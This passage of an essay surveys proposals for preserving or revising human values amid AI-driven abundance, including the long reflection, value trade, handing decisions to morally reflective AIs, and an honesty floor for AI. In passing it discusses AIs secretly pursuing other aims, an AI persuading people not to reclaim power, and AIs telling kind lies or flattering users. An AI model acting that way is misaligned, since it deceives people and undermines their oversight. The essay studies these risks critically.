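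AI workers might drift too, because they have to keep learning. The institution could reset them regularly to an earlier state, or ask many of them the same question and follow the majority. Suppose each of eleven AIs has a one-in-ten chance of having drifted on some question, independently of the others. The majority will then be wrong about three times in ten thousand. Voting doesn't help if learning pushes all of them the same way, so a very cautious institution might keep the AIs away from disturbing arguments, or even stop all work in philosophy.

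Outsiders could still overthrow the institution. But if most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set it up, it could keep copies of everything in many places and watch possible rivals closely enough to stop them from arming. Forethought claims only that such an institution is possible, not that people would want one.

Values might also settle without anyone planning it. Forethought suggests this could happen if technology stopped changing, people stopped dying, and AI systems could pursue any goal equally well, so that no set of values had a competitive advantage. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that parents may be able to choose their children's preferences. The young people who eventually outnumber Ana's generation might then vote the same way it does.

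Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* roughly estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the future's value, or how widely possible futures differ in value, by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is one person's judgement, and nobody can check it yet. Still, if the first arrangement might last, people can leave a question for later only if that arrangement keeps it open.

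### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should deliberately keep such questions open. His plan, described in *What is existential security*, a post of excerpts from the book, has three phases. Humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then works out what it wants, and only then tries to achieve it. Ord calls the second phase the long reflection, which the philosopher William MacAskill has also argued for.

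Estimates of the long reflection's length vary widely. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* cites Ord's "centuries (or more)", Hilary Greaves and colleagues' suggestion of tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill's remark that it might take a million years. Ana's two centuries would be at the short end of this range.

Under Ord's proposal, people who haven't finished reflecting could still do anything that they are confident is good or that they can undo. They would postpone steps that might fix the course of the future, such as trying to spread to the stars, an example from *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. Before taking such a step, they would need enough confidence in the general direction, but not a complete moral theory. In Ana's town, tables could be free from the first day, but people would have to make sure that the last person who knows how to cut a dovetail teaches someone before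 dying.

The usual criticism is that the first two phases can't be separated. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* says that making humanity safe almost certainly requires large and irreversible decisions about global government, settling space and enhancing people's minds. These are the decisions that people wanted to postpone. An online commenter worried that a world safe from dangerous technology might need so much policing that it never became free enough to reflect. Even without a tyrant, it might become so used to caution that nobody could argue for change.

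Preventing irreversible steps also takes power, and whoever has that power must decide which steps are irreversible. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, quotes Ord's own examples, which include genetically improving our biology. A treatment that stops ageing might well qualify. If the authorities postpone it, Ana dies at about eighty-five, which is also irreversible, and the reflection continues without her. If they allow it, she takes part at two hundred and forty, after two centuries of plenty. Neither choice keeps Ana as she is at forty until the reflection ends.

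If the reflection lasts a million years, it will span five thousand lifetimes of two hundred years, and the people who finish it will probably care about different things from the people who began it. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, quotes a passage in which Ord hopes we will take time to consider what "we truly desire". "We" could mean the people alive at the start, in which case their descendants would be deciding on their behalf, or whoever is alive at the end, in which case the reflection gives no special place to the values people had before abundance.

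A moral realist may not mind if abundance changes people's values, as long as it helps them see what is good. Anyone who thinks value depends on what people want should mind more. Letting some towns choose to live without the machines would be a partial remedy, because people with different lives would then take part in the argument. Ana could move to one of these towns, but it would need her tables less than a town that couldn't send for machines whenever it liked.

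The long reflection therefore protects people much better against hasty action than against value drift. If their values change for the worse during the wait, they may no longer want the good options that the wait kept open.

### Why more thought might not bring agreement

Ord's plan works best if people who reflect for long enough come to agree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that they probably won't, even with superintelligent advisers. It builds on an earlier conclusion that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, so people would have to agree on many details to reach one. If the range is wider, disagreement does less harm, because very different futures, such as a town of workshops and a town of card players, might both be excellent.

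Advanced AI would give people more opportunity to reflect. Each person could run billions of simulations of herself that think for millions of years from different starting points, and AI could correct her factual mistakes. But she might ignore the results. In Forethought's example, you might buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspect that, after endless reflection, you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger. A wiser version of you would also find it hard to persuade you, just as you would find it hard to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

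People today agree about many goods, including health and wealth. Forethought points out that these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once everyone has enough of them. Similarly, two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Ana at forty and Ana at two hundred and forty would agree about curing diseases and feeding everyone, but they disagree about what to do once that is done.

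Past moral progress doesn't reassure Forethought much either. Liberal values may have spread because rich industrial societies needed them or because countries that traded with each other had reasons to conform, and neither cause has to continue once machines do the work. Oppressed groups also won many reforms by protesting, but chickens can't protest, and engineers might one day design conscious AI servants that never complain.

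The main argument has two cases, depending on whether moral truths exist independently of what people think. If they do, they may be so strange that people learn them but don't act on them, or avoid learning them for fear of having to act. If they don't, people have no shared truth to converge on, and small differences remain even among those who seem to agree. Two people could both want as much pleasure in the world as possible and still disagree about which of countless unfamiliar experiences is the most pleasant.

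### Whether wealth leaves more room for moral aims

Abundance gives us one reason for optimism. A second coat matters less to you than the first, but a second child saved from malaria matters as much as the first. As people grow richer, they should therefore spend a larger share on others. Suppose Ana spends *s* dollars a year on herself and *g* dollars on improving the world, and values the result at

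*A* ln(*s*) + *bg*.

An extra dollar spent on herself adds about *A*/*s*, which shrinks as *s* grows, while an extra dollar spent on the world always adds *b*. She should spend on herself until *s* = *A*/*b* and give away the rest. If *A*/*b* is a million dollars, she keeps all of a $50,000 income but gives away 99.9 percent of a billion-dollar income, even though her preferences are the same in both cases.

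Forethought accepts the general point but doubts that the money would go to moral aims. Some selfish wants don't shrink in this way. Someone might want two thousand years of bliss exactly twice as much as one thousand, or want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. The same is true of positional goods, since a rich man may want a larger work of art than his rival's, however large that is. People may also spend their fortunes on a cause without asking whether it is a good one. With enough money, Ana might generously fund a planet of cabinetmakers when there may be better uses for the planet.

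Billionaires' giving today suggests that becoming rich is not enough to turn most of a person's spending towards others. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 percent. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that return, though some may be planning to give more when they die, so the figure could understate their generosity. The lottery studies found no great moral change either.

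Wealth might still move towards people with moral aims, because those who care about the distant future save more. If patient people's wealth grows by 3 percent a year and everyone else's by 1 percent, two groups that start with equal wealth will be far apart after two hundred years, with the patient group about fifty times richer. Waiting two centuries would therefore change who has the money as well as what people want, and the money could go to patient people who are selfish or badly mistaken.

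### What trade could achieve

People who disagree can still trade. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob hates litter, so he starts recycling in return for her not littering, and both think the world has improved. A much larger trade might leave the Milky Way to people who want ordinary good lives and give the other galaxies to a small group who want as much happiness as possible. Each group would get nearly everything it wants because each cares most about something the other hardly values.

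Trade is less useful between people who want the same resources for different purposes. Two believers who want every temple for different gods have little to offer each other, though either could make a deal with an environmentalist. Ana could probably trade for a valley of workshops, since people who prefer cards don't need the valley. She would find it harder to bargain for cabinetmaking to remain an occupation in her own town, because her neighbours would have to wait for their tables.

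A trade between the two Anas is harder still to arrange. The older one doesn't exist yet when the younger one needs to bargain, so an AI would have to represent her by predicting what she would want. Once the older Ana does exist, the younger one can no longer hold her to the deal. Forethought expects AI to make contracts that nobody can break, which would solve the problem of enforcement but not of prediction. If the AI predicted the older Ana's wishes wrongly, an unbreakable contract would lock in the mistake, though on a small scale.

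Timing also affects what people will accept in a bargain. Many people who are not yet rich might settle for comfort and security and leave distant galaxies to others. Once they have comfort, they may want the galaxies too. This is a reason to make some bargains early, whereas Ord's plan is to make the large decisions late.

Threats could undo the good these trades do. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture a great many of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over his share. Even if people rarely carried out such threats, the few they did carry out could do more harm than all the trades did good. A dictator or a majority could also ban whatever a minority most wanted. So this approach has to settle the rules of exchange and the protections against threats and concentrated power. Under those rules, each person may revise her own values, and if they go wrong, most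 of the damage stays within her share.

Forethought remains fairly pessimistic. One of its authors once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1 percent of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate only to between 5 and 10 percent.

### Handing the decisions to AIs that revise their own values

If humans are unlikely to find or follow the right values, perhaps AIs should do it. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs could be more virtuous than people, cleverer, and fast enough to manage a world full of other AIs. It proposes that they make most of the important decisions and change their own values when they meet a good moral argument. They would follow any moral truths they discovered. If they found none, they would act like a parliament in which each moral view had seats in proportion to the support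 it would have among people who had reflected ideally.

The handover would come only after people had strong evidence that the AIs weren't secretly pursuing other aims, had stable preferences, and were good at philosophy. The AIs would also have to run smaller things well, such as a company, before they ran anything larger. Governments could also require AIs from rival companies to agree on a plan, so that it didn't reflect only one company's values. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the handover might happen gradually, through political rights for conscious AIs, which would eventually outnumber people.

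Many readers will object that this takes the vote away from humanity. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all future conscious beings are likely to be digital, so a government of humans alone would exclude far more of these beings. We also give power to elected representatives, and a human veto over a much wiser AI might be like an amateur's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But we know Carlsen is better because he wins, and we have no similar way to check whether an AI is right when it tells Ana that play is better than work.

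This makes the philosophy test especially hard. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs reason better than the best humans, but also wants AIs that sometimes reach conclusions no human holds. A philosopher reading such a conclusion has to decide whether the AI is wiser or has gone wrong, much as the ordinary Joe Carlsmith had to decide about Galaxy Joe. If the AIs conclude that there are no moral truths, the seats in parliament depend on what people would think after ideal reflection, which brings back the difficulties with extrapolated preferences.

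We might dislike what the AIs decide. Bentham's Bulldog answers that values will drift over a very long time unless someone locks them in, so the future will be strange anyway, and we should prefer one shaped by careful thought. This is a fair reply to someone who hopes that leaving things alone will preserve present values, but it is less relevant to how the change should happen. Ana may accept that a long life will change her beyond recognition and still refuse to let an AI decide who she becomes. Ammann's account of legitimate change supports her, because legitimacy on that account depends partly on how far a person determines the change herself.

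Bentham's Bulldog also offers a compromise in which people keep the solar system and the AIs decide about the rest of the universe. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so this could satisfy almost everyone. But it does not settle the question of the workshops, because Ana's town is in the solar system and its people would still have to choose between her present and later preferences.

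Bentham's Bulldog would like people to have a legal way to take power back if the AIs' values go wrong, at least if people hand over power early. The AIs should also treat their own conclusions as tentative. Both safeguards are sensible, but they are weakest in the case we fear most. An AI that had come to value the wrong things might be very good at persuading people not to use the legal process.

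### Leaving no fingerprints

In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers the problem from the position of the people building AI. He accepts that a small group may have to act to prevent a catastrophe if others won't. But he says they should then make the future great "on its own terms", without locking in their own moral opinions, those of their company or country, or those of humanity today. He asks the reader to imagine the Romans locking in their morals two thousand years ago.

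Soares's advice conflicts with the handover less than it seems to, because Bentham's Bulldog also opposes locking in present values. But the builders of a morally reflective AI would have to decide what counts as virtue and good philosophy, and these choices could influence everything the AI later concludes. His advice at least gives them a reason to distrust a design whose results would please people like themselves.

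Nobody can follow it completely, because somebody has to decide whose wishes count and which changes of mind are improvements, and those decisions also influence the outcome. Readers of the post argued about whether the Romans themselves would have regretted locking in their values. One compared them to a five-year-old who fixes her future career, since Roman values wouldn't have survived reflection. Another replied that history is poor evidence for this, because a conquered people's descendants may share the conqueror's values without anybody having reflected on them. Two hundred years of plenty could likewise change Ana's values without any reflection on her part.

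In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) leave more of the decision to the people an AI serves. They want AI to help people flourish, with users and communities choosing what flourishing means for them. If Ana asked her AI to hold her to her love of difficult work, it would be helping her with a goal she had set herself. This approach works well in ordinary life, but it leaves open what the AI should do when the older Ana cancels the request, or when Ana and her town want different things.

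### Fixing only part of our values

People who fear both lock-in and open-ended revision might hold a few things fixed and let the rest change. The engineer who warned that an AI serving people's values could also change them suggested two such anchors. The first is the genetic part of human values, measured at about the time superintelligent AI arrives. With that fixed, societies could develop in any direction that avoided catastrophe and gave people plenty of what humans naturally like, such as happy children, kittens, gardens and water slides.

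The genetic basis of these likings has probably changed little in three hundred thousand years, so fashion should have fairly little effect on them. They also leave a great deal undecided. The workshops and the card tables both satisfy them, since people evolved to enjoy being useful and playing games. Besides a fondness for kittens, natural selection probably gave us some of our appetite for revenge and rank, so an AI needs a further standard to decide which inherited feelings to serve.

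Another danger is that an AI maximising the number of people who will ever enjoy these things might allow almost nothing that carried the slightest risk. A 0.1 percent chance of extinction per century gives humanity an average of a hundred thousand more years, and a 0.01 percent chance gives it a million. Cutting the risk from the first level to the second therefore makes humanity's expected future ten times longer, and hardly any improvement in daily life could match that. The engineer suggested treating the likings mainly as standards for a society to meet, which avoids some of this danger but gives the AI less guidance.

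His second anchor would let values change but charge for the distance. The AI would give each possible world the score

*U* − *μd*,

where *U* is how well people living there would like it, *d* is how far their values are from those people held just before superintelligent AI, and *μ* sets the price of change. We might measure *d* by asking both groups a long list of moral questions and counting how many they answer differently, with more weight on the important ones.

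Suppose a playing Ana would give her world 12 points and a working Ana would give hers 10, and that two centuries of play would change her answers to a fifth of the questions. The world of play then scores 12 − 0.2*μ*, so the AI chooses it if *μ* is below 10 and keeps the workshops if *μ* is above 10. The engineer had no method for choosing *μ*. If Ana would come to love play in either world, the same penalty applies to both worlds and doesn't affect the choice.

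A penalty for distance from present values also penalizes Ana for learning. Giving up a prejudice may be penalized as much as giving up craftsmanship, and present values include much prejudice. The engineer considered anchoring to the values of everyone who has ever lived, to reduce our own time's influence. Only about one in fourteen of those people is alive today, so this would bring in many opinions from before modern science. He also considered having the AI simulate many slightly different histories, discard the disasters, and choose a future that people in the other histories would approve of. That would reduce the influence of historical accidents, but nobody knows how to simulate even one such history.

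### A floor of honesty and accuracy

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, set fixed standards for the AI's conduct and leave most human values free to vary. An AI should be as competent as possible at solving people's problems, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may not break these limits to get a better result, but it can always decline a request. For instance, it may help a salesman write a persuasive pitch, but it may not invent a satisfied customer to include in it.

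They don't trust people's preferences to supply these standards. People say they want the truth, but they tend to reward an AI for agreeing with them. Local customs can be no better. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which 68 percent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. An AI that adapted to such habits would help keep them going.

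The floor also forbids kind lies. An AI that cared only about outcomes might exaggerate how well a medicine works so that patients take it more reliably. It might tell Ana that a family across the lake is waiting anxiously for her table, when the family already has four tables. Kazeev and Phan would rule out both lies. They point out that CEV might allow them, because idealised humanity could decide that some deception is good for us.

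This floor protects Ana. Her AI would have to correct her if she expected people in a rich town to go on needing furniture, and admit that it didn't know what she would love in two centuries. But it doesn't settle whether the AI should serve Ana as she is at forty or as she would be at two hundred and forty. Kazeev and Phan would probably count work versus play among the legitimate disagreements that AI should adapt to, and they define competence by the user's goal, which for Ana changes between those ages.

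An AI could also change what she wants without telling her anything false. Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty rules out strategic omissions, so the AI should tell her what it is doing if it aims to change her. The definition applies much less if the change is only a side effect of giving everyone furniture.

Lawfulness could even work against her. Kazeev and Phan use the term mainly to mean that officials apply rules predictably to everyone, and they accept that some laws are unjust. If a town of card players voted to turn the last workshops into a casino, and the officials applied the law evenly, the floor would require the AI to describe the casino accurately but would give it no reason to resist the plan.

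### Combining the proposals

A society could combine several of these ideas by requiring honest AI while it reflected, letting people trade over what they disagreed about, and giving morally reflective AIs a voice before giving them power. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. Ana's town might protect the workshops for twenty years at a time and vote before each renewal, which would avoid binding the older Ana for two centuries. But after ten renewals the voters may have changed as gradually as Gandhi did with his weaker pills. Someone also has to decide whether the workshops stay or go if the vote is tied.

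| Proposal | Fixed at the start | Who may revise the rest | If values go wrong | What happens to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | A ban on irreversible steps | Everyone who takes part | The options remain, but people may not want the good ones | The craft survives, and she helps decide its future if she lives long enough |
| Trade between differing values (Forethought) | Rules of exchange and protection from threats | Each person, for her own share | Most damage stays within one share | She can probably get a valley of workshops, but not a town that needs her |
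| Morally reflective AIs (Bentham's Bulldog) | Tests of the AIs' motives and reasoning | The AIs | People try to take power back by law | AIs decide about the galaxies, and her town may still have to decide about the workshops |
| No fingerprints (Soares) | As few of the builders' opinions as possible | Later people | Later people correct them, if they still can | Nobody binds her to the values of today or promises her customers |
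| Evolved dispositions | Inherited human likings | Each society, within those limits | The AI resists changes that people naturally hate | She gets a good life, at the bench or at the card table |
| Penalty for distance | Values from just before superintelligent AI | Everyone, at a price | Large changes need large benefits | A high price favours the workshops and a low one lets her change |
| Fixed floor (Kazeev and Phan) | Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness in the AI | Users and communities | The AI won't lie or break the law for them | She hears the truth about both lives, and the AI still needs to know which Ana to serve |
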